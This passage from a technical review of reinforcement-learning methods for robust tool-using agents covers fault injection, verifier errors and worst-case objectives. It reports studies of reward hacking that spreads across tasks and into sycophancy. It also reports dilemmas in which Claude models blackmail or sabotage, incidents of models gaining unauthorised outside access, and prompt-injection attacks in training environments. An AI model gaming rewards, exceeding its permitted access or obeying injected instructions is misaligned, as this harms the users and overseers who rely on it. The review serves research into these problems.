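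| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, no extended reasoning | 52 | 49 | 34 |

Tool faults did more damage than difficult users. When a tool fails to return a price, an agent can't guess it the way it can often guess what a vague customer means. Execution failures were the worst tool fault, and contradictory instructions were the worst user fault. Qwen3-Max led GPT-5.2 by six points on clean tasks but trailed it by five with faulty tools. A company with unreliable tools would therefore choose the wrong model if it looked only at the average on clean tasks.

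Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They suggest that reasoning models invent explanations for faulty data instead of discarding it. Their τ²-bench scores are more favorable to reasoning, however. For six of the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning version lost a smaller share of its score to tool noise.

The finer details are less reliable. The airline scores are consistent with a test of only 12 tasks, each tried four times. All 16 models in the airline breakdown have the same score with and without boundary probing, so this kind of noise apparently had no effect there. In food delivery, most models did better when users added irrelevant information, and o3's score rose from 39% to 56%. These oddities can't explain the losses from tool noise, which are too large and too consistent, but a gap of a few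 points between two models or two kinds of user noise means little.

### Practising with faults

Chinese delivery company Meituan, whose researchers helped to build this benchmark, has also tested a remedy. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, added faults to the training of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their method works as follows:

1. Before a task starts, a language model may make the simulated customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded. The customer's goal stays the same, so a correct result still earns the reward.
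2. While the agent works, the same model randomly changes some tool results into errors, cuts them short, falsifies them or pads them.
3. The agent attempts each task many times, and at most half of the attempts contain noise.
4. The algorithm compares clean attempts only with other clean attempts, and noisy ones only with other noisy ones.
5. Training begins without noise. When the success rates on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks differ by less than five percentage points, the program makes that type of noise harder and more frequent.

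Comparing clean and noisy attempts separately gives more weight to success under difficult conditions. If six of eight clean attempts and two of eight noisy ones succeed, pooling all 16 would give every success an advantage of +1. With separate groups, a clean success gets about +0.58 and a noisy success about +1.73.

However, the schedule adds more of a fault once the model handles it well, whereas a worst-case objective such as group DRO would put more weight on whichever fault the model handled worst.

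As a baseline, Chen and colleagues trained the same models without noise, using the same underlying algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (a variant of GRPO). The table shows the models' success rates, averaged over three τ²-bench domains and three VitaBench domains.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| 8B, clean training | 28.6 | 22.1 |
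| 8B, training with noise | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| 32B, before training | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| 32B, clean training | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| 32B, training with noise | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Clean training alone raised the noisy scores by 7.2 and 6.0 points, and adding noise to the training raised them by another 3.8 and 4.7. So more than half of the improvement under noise came from getting better at the tasks in general. Training with noise also improved the clean scores slightly, and it beat the baseline in all six domains at both sizes.

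The weakest domain was online travel, where the noise-trained 32B model solved 9.5% of noisy tasks, compared with 7.5% for the baseline. The model solved only 9.75% of tasks without noise, so noise accounted for little of the difficulty.

Training with too much noise was worse than training with none. On food delivery, the 8B model scored 21.5% under noise after training with the full method and 16.0% after clean training. When every training attempt contained noise, it scored only 13.25% under noise, and its clean score fell to 14.75%, barely above the untrained model's 13.75%. The simulated hopping robots had a similar problem when they trained on their worst runs from the start. Removing the schedule mattered less, lowering the score under noise by 1.5 points.

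Records of individual attempts show that the agents learned to act on the information they gathered. In one retail task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools kept producing errors. The untrained model collected all the information, then began recommending desk lamps and never made the return. Chen and colleagues found 23 retail tasks that only the noise-trained model solved under noise. In 78% of them, the untrained model also gathered the facts but failed to take the decisive action.

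This kind of training could also teach the agent to check for an existing booking before trying again. In the paper's formula, the noise generator rewrites a result that the tool has already produced, so the agent can get an error message even though its booking went through. If the verifier penalises duplicates, retrying without checking lowers the agent's reward. But Chen and colleagues don't report duplicate actions separately, so it isn't clear whether their agents learned to check.

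The tests also resemble the training. According to the appendix, both used tasks from the same six domains and nearly the same kinds of faults. The experiment is good evidence that practising with particular faults helps the agent handle those faults. To find out whether it learned to handle faults in general, the researchers could leave one kind out of training and test on it.

### Adding noise to 10,000 environments

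Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger version of the experiment. The company trained a 560-billion-parameter model in over 10,000 environments from more than 20 domains and gradually added user and tool noise.

A program first builds a network of more than 60 connected tools and their databases for each domain. It then extracts smaller environments from the network, each with at least 20 tools and one task. Many of the 10,000 environments therefore share tools and database formats. They are more varied than 10,000 trips booked through one system, but less varied than the systems of 10,000 companies. Meituan kept the domains' shares of training roughly equal and gave extra attempts to tasks with low success rates. This shifts training effort towards difficult tasks, though the published objective is still an average.

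The report includes the comparison needed to separate breadth from noise. "Before" is the model after fine-tuning on worked examples but before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Broad training without noise raised the noisy scores by 7.0 points on VitaBench and 3.4 on τ²-bench. The clean scores rose much more, so the gap between clean and noisy scores grew from 3.7 to 15.3 points on VitaBench and from 20.0 to 24.9 on τ²-bench. Adding noise to the training then raised the noisy scores by a further 7.2 and 4.9 points, more than all of the earlier reinforcement learning had, without lowering the clean scores.

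The likely reason is that even thousands of environments with perfect tools never expose the agent to faulty ones. As with the rare booking systems, the result depends on their share of the training mixture, and adding more environments with perfect tools leaves that share at zero. Training across many environments can prepare an agent for faulty tools only if some of those environments include them.

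The comparison doesn't include step counts, so extra training may explain part of the difference. The noise-trained model still lost 30% of its VitaBench score under noise, compared with 53% without noise training. In Meituan's tests of other developers' models, GPT-5.2 lost 22%, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 29%, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 42% and Qwen3-235B lost 55%. Some of those models may also have trained with faults, so we can't tell from these results how much the breadth of their training helped.

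### Random faults and chosen faults

Noise training is a form of domain randomization, which *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also applies to agents that use tools. Noise training raises the average reward over randomly generated faults. Training on a worst-case objective would instead prepare the agent for an adversary who picks the most damaging fault.

Random and adversarially chosen faults can produce very different success rates, even when the number of faults is the same. Suppose a booking takes ten tool calls, and the agent can recover from a failure in any of them except the payment confirmation. If one call fails, the agent succeeds 90% of the time when that call is chosen at random, but never when an adversary chooses it.

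Wang and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the start or end. They suggest this is because agents are more cautious at first and have fewer choices left at the end. An adversary would exploit this by targeting the middle of the task, which random noise hits only by chance.

Their own noise lies between the two cases, because they tuned it to hurt o3 but it doesn't adapt to the model under test. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as a score under this noise, and may be worse. Meituan injected noise at random and averaged the results over several rounds, which is even further from a worst-case measurement.

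Hostile text is a more realistic kind of chosen fault, such as a hotel description that contains an instruction to book a more expensive room. *ToolHazard* (2026) builds 60 training environments with such attacks, separate from its 28 test environments. The reward is the score for completing the user's task minus a score for obeying the injected instruction. Training still averages over attacks that the developers prepared in advance. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) instead trains an attacking model and a defending agent together, so the attacks change as the defence improves.

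### Reward errors that averaging can't cancel

All of these methods assume that the verifier recognises success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on another property of the response, such as the presence of a keyword.

Random errors weaken the learning signal but leave its direction intact. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. An agent with true success rate $p$ then has the expected reward

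$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$$

With $\rho^+ = 10\%$ and $\rho^- = 20\%$, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.66. The better agent still gets more reward on average, as it does whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

A systematic error can make the reward rank worse itineraries above better ones. If a verifier accepts any itinerary ending with the words "all conditions checked", an agent that always adds this phrase earns a reward of 1.0 without planning anything, and more training will make the phrase more common.

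Whether breadth helps depends on how the errors are related. Write the error in environment $e$ as $c + \varepsilon_e$, where $c$ is common to all environments and $\varepsilon_e$ varies independently around zero. Over $N$ equally weighted environments, the average error is

$$c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \varepsilon_e$$

The second part shrinks as $N$ grows, but $c$ stays the same. If separate teams write the verifiers, a trick that works in 1% of environments adds little to the average, unless the agent learns to recognise where it works. If the same flaw appears in every environment, training on a thousand of them rewards the trick as strongly as training on one. A worst-case objective doesn't solve this either, because the cheating agent has the highest measured reward in every environment and therefore the highest minimum.

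Current training methods can introduce the same error into many tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.2's general environments, an agent wrote the requests, the solutions and the verifiers, so anything it consistently got wrong could recur in many of the 1,827 environments. Chen and colleagues likewise used a single trained Qwen3-32B model to score attempts across their domains. Neither case shows that a shared error occurred, but counting environments wouldn't reveal one.

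*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect directly on arithmetic problems by altering a correct verifier so that simple patterns triggered wrong verdicts. Depending on the pattern, training slowed down, stopped improving too early or collapsed. The overall rate of wrong verdicts at the start did not predict which outcome would occur. According to the review in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), earlier experiments had mostly flipped rewards at random and found that RLVR tolerated the errors quite well. A developer who measures only a verifier's error rate could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

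### How far a learned exploit spreads

Reward hacking learned in one environment can carry over to others that don't have the same flaw. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of test-gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on a small arithmetic puzzle also cheated on programming problems, though less often on the harder ones.

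Broad training is attractive because what a model learns on one task can transfer to others, but bad habits can transfer too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links reinforcement learning to substantially higher rates of reward hacking on identical tasks, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of training environments.

Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), wider misbehaviour rose clearly when models began to hack, and runs that never hacked showed no such rise. Prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable kept this misbehaviour close to the level in models that had never hacked. A forum post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports that its model learned context-dependent hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become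 more broadly misaligned. In either case, developers can't rely on new environments to expose a cheat, because the model may find another one there.

### Passing the test without passing the audit

Training on more cases like the test can hide a weakness instead of removing it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action.

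| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | about 1% |

Training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

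A very different dataset did better. In it, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical problem, and has no tools or opportunity to do harm itself. The dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas, but it gave the same improvement on the test and the best overall result in the separate assessment. Using training data unlike the test seems to have mattered more for robustness than the number of examples.

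Variety doesn't explain all of this, because the advice data also contained only one kind of conversation. The quality of the answers was crucial too, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

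Kutasov and colleagues tested variety in reinforcement learning more directly. Their original environments contained harmful requests in a simple chat. They kept the requests but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The model never needed the tools, yet it improved faster on the dilemmas, by a margin they describe in the results section as small but significant. This supports the case for varied environments, even when the variety looks irrelevant to the task. They don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

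Real faults can also be ones that no prepared test covers. Anthropic later investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Before release, Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Some of the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this biased reasoning on a held-out test, but even the newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of one incident.

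## Experiments with explicit worst-case objectives

Neither broad training nor training with added faults maximises worst-case reward. In 2025 and 2026, a few research groups tried to train language models directly for weak cases. In the clearest trial, on puzzles, mathematics and science questions, accuracy on the weakest task was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than with the best ordinary method. A Tencent study reports gains of similar size, but mostly in average scores, and its method favours problems that the model can already solve sometimes. All of these experiments used questions with a single answer, not agents working in software environments.

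### How the Tencent study groups and weights problems

Panaganti and colleagues applied group DRO to about 14,100 mathematics problems without using topic or difficulty labels. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared two new methods with ordinary GRPO.

Both methods sort the problems into ten bins by how well the current model does on them. For each problem, they record whether at least one of eight attempts succeeded and average this result over the problem's recent appearances. Bin 0 holds problems with an average below 10%, bin 1 those between 10% and 20%, and so on. Problems change bins as the model improves, but only after crossing a boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move them back and forth.

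Prompt-GDRO changes how much each problem counts. A weighting rule, called the "adversary", keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and gives bins with higher losses exponentially more weight. Training then multiplies the advantage of each attempt by its bin's weight, up to a maximum of 15.

Rollout-GDRO changes the number of attempts instead. In ordinary training, the model makes 4 attempts at every problem, while under Rollout-GDRO it makes between 2 and 12, still averaging 4. In theory, noise in the model's updates is lowest when the number of attempts is proportional to the square root of a bin's variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 9 and 1, they should get 6 and 2 attempts per problem respectively, which cuts the total variance by 20% compared with 4 each. Because this reduces average noise, Rollout-GDRO is not a worst-case objective in the usual sense, despite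 its name.

The study reports that bins 5 and above at one point received over 80% of the 4B model's attempts while holding under 20% of its problems. But with a mean of four attempts per problem and a maximum of 12, those bins could have received at most 60% of the attempts, so the published figure probably compares attempts per problem across bins.

### The soft worst-group formula

Strict group DRO puts all the weight on the bin with the highest loss. Exponential weights correspond to a smoother objective. If $L_b$ is the loss in bin $b$, $B$ the number of bins and $\eta$ a sharpness setting, the objective and the weight of each bin are

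$$\mathcal{R}_\eta = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b} \qquad\qquad q_b = \frac{e^{\eta L_b}}{\sum_{j} e^{\eta L_j}}$$

The objective always lies between the highest loss and the highest loss plus $(\log B)/\eta$. A large $\eta$ therefore gives nearly strict group DRO, while an $\eta$ near zero gives every bin the same weight. Suppose that there are three bins, in which the model fails 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and that these failure rates are the losses:

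| Sharpness $\eta$ | Weight of 90% bin | Weight of 50% bin | Weight of 10% bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.65 | 42.3% | 32.6% | 25.1% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Panaganti and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.65, which in this example gives weights much closer to equal than to the worst case. The weights in their experiments may be more extreme, because they also divide each bin's loss by its share of the batch so that rare bins can also get high weights. At the same loss, a bin with 5% of the problems can then get a score ten times as high as a bin with 50%. Some of a bin's weight may therefore come from how rare its problems are instead of how hard they are.

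A more serious problem is that the study uses the GRPO loss instead of failure rates. The GRPO loss is an average of advantages, and the advantages of all attempts at a prompt add up to zero. Until an update changes the model, the published formula therefore gives every problem a loss of zero, apart from a small drift penalty, however often the model solves it. Differences between bins appear only as the model moves away from the version that made the attempts.

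Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out a version of this problem in *Multi-Task GRPO*: a task the model always fails can have the same GRPO loss as one it always solves. They set their weights from the rewards instead of the loss. Prompt-GDRO, as published, has no direct way to find the bin with the highest failure rate.

### Which bins gained weight

The Tencent paper describes its bins inconsistently. By definition, bin 0 holds the problems the model solves least often, but one caption labels them as solved, and other captions label the highest bins as the hardest.

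The training records show that the definition is right. At the end of training, the 1.7B model had about 45% of its problems in bin 0, while the 8B model had almost none in bin 0 and most in bins 8 and 9. If bin 0 held the solved problems, the smallest model would have been far better at mathematics than the largest.

In the later part of training, the weights peaked in bins 6 to 8, where at least one of eight attempts succeeds 60% to 90% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in eight is $1-(1-p)^8$, so a single attempt at these problems succeeds only about 11% to 25% of the time. In bin 0, a single attempt succeeds less than 1.3% of the time.

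A worst-case objective would have given bin 0 the most weight. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO instead gave more weight to problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem. It later slightly favoured problems solved less often than the typical one, but only for the 8B model. The method thus works mainly as a curriculum that emphasises difficult problems within the model's reach.

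More weight on bin 0 might not have helped much. Four attempts at a problem with a 1% success rate include both successes and failures only about 4% of the time, compared with 37% to 68% for problems in bins 6 to 8. When all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so multiplying the advantages by 15 has no effect.

### What improved in the Tencent study

The table shows the published pass@8 scores, the average single-attempt score on six benchmarks, and the score on AIME, the benchmark where every model did worst.

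| Model and training | Pass@8 | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 50.7 | 25.8 | 5.4 |
| 1.7B, Prompt-GDRO | 55.7 | 29.7 | 6.9 |
| 1.7B, Rollout-GDRO | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 56.3 | 38.0 | 11.3 |
| 4B, Prompt-GDRO | 63.7 | 43.6 | 12.9 |
| 4B, Rollout-GDRO | 62.3 | 43.5 | 14.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 62.0 | 43.6 | 14.4 |
| 8B, Prompt-GDRO | 67.6 | 46.9 | 16.0 |
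| 8B, Rollout-GDRO | 67.8 | 46.1 | 15.6 |

Panaganti and colleagues report pass@8 gains over GRPO of about 9% to 13%, or 5 to 7 percentage points. AIME scores rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points, less than the average gain across the six benchmarks in every comparison. The two years of AIME contain 60 problems, so a 1.3-point gain means less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the whole set.

All of these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. Picking the peak raises every score, especially for runs that fluctuate more. Results at a fixed step, with several runs per method, would be more convincing.

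The study measures worst-group performance directly in one small test on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO based on fixed classes, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The adversary for the fixed classes concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the Prompt-GDRO adversary spread its weight over about 24. The paper doesn't define these groups, and there are too many for them to be the ten difficulty bins. It also doesn't report average accuracy for the same runs, so the worst group may have improved only because accuracy rose overall.

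Even a large gain in the weakest difficulty bin would be little evidence of how the model performs in deployment. A deployment environment, such as a customer's booking system, doesn't correspond to a bin of problems that are currently hard for the model, and the bins change throughout training. The authors leave tests under distribution shift to future work.

### Training for the weakest task

Ramesh and colleagues used different kinds of task as the groups, a division that a user might care about. Their objective maximises average reward while limiting the reward gap between any two tasks. When they allowed no gap at all, nearly all the weight went to whichever task currently had the lowest reward, and the others went almost untrained for long periods. Their method, MT-GRPO, therefore also bases the weights on how fast each task is improving. A setting, $\lambda$, determines how much low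 reward counts relative to slow progress, and a higher $\lambda$ brings the method closer to a strict worst-case objective.

Changing the task weights alone wasn't enough. In one run, the weights assigned about 80% of training to ARC, a set of pattern puzzles, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the prompts that produced a learning signal. The other ARC prompts produced none because all attempts earned the same reward. MT-GRPO solves this by drawing new prompts until each task supplies its intended share of usable ones.

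The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model with three billion parameters, on ARC, Zebra logic puzzles and Countdown, a number game. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that replaces prompts without a learning signal but doesn't control each task's share.

| Training | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
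| Equal shares of usable prompts | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| MT-GRPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 58.8 | – |

MT-GRPO raised the score on the worst task by 28.5 points over GRPO. Training with equal shares of usable prompts from each task achieved 24.3 points of this, although its objective is still an average over tasks. Adaptive weights, which favour the weakest task, added the other 4.2 points. In this experiment, making sure that each task contributed to learning mattered much more than favouring the weakest one. However, GRPO made fewer attempts per step than the methods that replace prompts, so extra computing may explain part of the improvement. The paper reports that MT-GRPO's average score was also higher than the baselines'.

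With nine tasks, covering each kind of puzzle at three levels of difficulty, the worst-case objective reached 46.3% accuracy on the worst task at $\lambda = 1.2$, about 6 points above DAPO and 16 above GRPO. However, average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. At low $\lambda$, the method did better than DAPO on the hard tasks and worse on the easy ones.

The gains were larger for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions. Its worst score was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with MT-GRPO at $\lambda = 0.2$. MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final worst score in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours.

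These results are good evidence that an explicit objective can protect the weakest of a few known tasks. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method aims for robustness only within the training mixture, not on new kinds of puzzles.

### Worst responses and worst environments

Several methods use CVaR or a related measure, but usually over a model's responses instead of over environments. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on the lowest returns, using scores from a reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) states the risk-averse objective as

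$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\right]$$

where $G(x,Y)$ is the reward, less a drift penalty, for response $Y$ to prompt $x$. CVaR here is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses to one prompt, and the objective then averages over prompts.

This can favour a model that does worse in its weakest environment. Suppose one travel agent fails 10% of its attempts at every task in all ten booking systems, while another fails every attempt in one system and none in the others. Both succeed 90% of the time on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no drift penalty, the first agent scores 0, because the worst tenth of its responses to every prompt all fail. The second scores 0.9, because it always succeeds in nine of the ten systems. CVaR over the worst tenth of systems would reverse the ranking, giving the first agent 0.9 and the second 0.

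*RiskPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to RLVR. It gives extra weight to the lowest part of the reward distribution and leaves the best-scoring samples out of the update. This shifts training towards difficult cases, but doesn't require the success rate to rise in any particular environment or task.

An objective can also be so pessimistic that the model stops learning. *DVPO* (2025) examined a worst-case version of Proximal Policy Optimization that uses pessimistic estimates of future reward and found that this version explored too little.

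Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, built distributionally robust versions of two methods for learning from human preferences, trained them on one preference dataset and tested them on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on some tasks such as reasoning, and the robust training methods also did better on the unfamiliar tasks. This supports the idea that a worst-case objective can help beyond its training data, but the experiments covered preference learning, not environments with verifiers.

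"Robust" in a method's name may also mean that isolated scoring errors have less influence on training, as in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026).

### Few worst-case trials with agents

Experiments with tool-using agents have mostly used random faults. *AgentRobustBench* randomises text, the list of available tools and information relevant to the reward, basing its changes on failures seen in real products or documented in research. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes random tool calls fail during training, then tests the agents with working tools. Agents tolerated occasional failures, but their test scores clearly declined when 10% of calls failed during training. This measures how much an unreliable environment harms training, not whether the training prepares an agent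 for faulty tools.

Adversarial environment design comes closer to worst-case training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists it among current ways to build environments for reasoning models, but not all of the survey's examples are designed to find the worst case. OMNI-EPIC, for instance, writes new environments as code and keeps those that are learnable and novel. MAESTRO, described in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), chooses combinations of environments and other players in which the agent's regret is highest, so it favours hard but solvable ones.

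A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a tool-using agent to maximise success in its worst environment. The closest example among language-model agents is AgentSafeEvo, which trains an attacker and an agent together but is limited to security attacks. The search also found no comparison between using a worst-case objective and adding environments at equal compute.

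Such a comparison would be fairly simple to design. A developer could train one agent on ten booking systems with a worst-system objective and another on 100 systems with an average objective, using the same total number of attempts. The developer would then test both on many tasks in each of 50 held-out systems and compare their success rates in the systems where each did worst. A third agent, trained on 100 systems with the worst-system objective, would show whether the two approaches work better together. Until someone runs this experiment, the best direct evidence on how far breadth can replace a worst-case objective comes from experiments on simulated robots.

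### How common sampling rules treat the hardest cases

Developers who optimise an average still choose which prompts to train on, and that choice can resemble worst-case training or work against it. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, by Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), uses both approaches with the same prediction method. For simulated control, the method selects tasks with nearly the highest predicted risk. For language models, it selects prompts with a predicted success rate near a target of about 50%. Wen and colleagues also evaluate the two differently, reporting CVaR for the robust control tasks but average accuracy for language models.

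One reason to prefer half-solved prompts is that they provide the most to learn from. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO trains a model to prefer its successful responses over its failed ones, with a strength proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. This factor is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.1 at 1% and zero at 0%. It is compatible with Davis and Recht's result that GRPO values a one-point improvement more at the extremes. Their result concerns how much an improvement is worth, while this factor concerns how strongly the model's attempts point towards one.

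Many training systems go further and remove prompts that give no signal. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAPO's replacement rule and another that uses less compute because it skips some prompts before making any attempts. The second rule skips a prompt with probability $1-p_e^{\,z}$, where $z$ is the number of times in a row that the prompt has given no signal. With $p_e = 0.5$, it skips a prompt 87.5% of the time after three such results in a row. Both rules treat a problem the model can't solve the same way as one it has mastered.

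The table compares several rules on four equally common booking systems, where an agent succeeds 0%, 10%, 50% and 95% of the time. It shows each system's share of the prompts used for training or, for the soft worst-group rule, the system's weight.

| Rule | 0% system | 10% system | 50% system | 95% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Replace prompts without a signal, 8 attempts each | 0% | 30% | 52% | 18% |
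| Equal shares of usable prompts | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Choose prompts nearest to 50% success | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Soft worst group, $\eta = 5$ | 59% | 36% | 5% | under 1% |
| Strict worst group | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest regret, if the 0% system is impossible | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing prompts that give no training signal removes the worst system, which has a 0% success rate, and gives the half-solved one more than half of the training. As with DeepSeek-AI's pass@100 filter, this is right only if the removed system is impossible to solve or has a broken verifier.

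Adaptive difficulty tends to favour hard cases, but RLVE, which adapts the difficulty within each environment, gives no extra training to an environment where the model makes no progress. Meituan gives extra attempts to tasks with low success rates, which is closer to a worst-case rule.

Methods that learn which prompts to train on also tend to optimise average performance. *Actor-Curator* (2026) selects problems to maximise expected reward over a fixed distribution. Zhang and colleagues choose training prompts that improve accuracy on a small held-out set of target problems. A developer could bring this method closer to worst-case training by filling that set with tasks from the weakest environment, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments use mathematics benchmarks.

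With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO cannot learn from the 0% system under any choice of weights. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem for software-repair agents by giving different rewards to attempts with the same verdict. For the travel agent, a failed attempt that found the existing booking could get a higher reward than one that never looked for it. Training with a worst-case objective could then reinforce the better failed attempts, provided that the extra rewards measure progress towards a correct booking.
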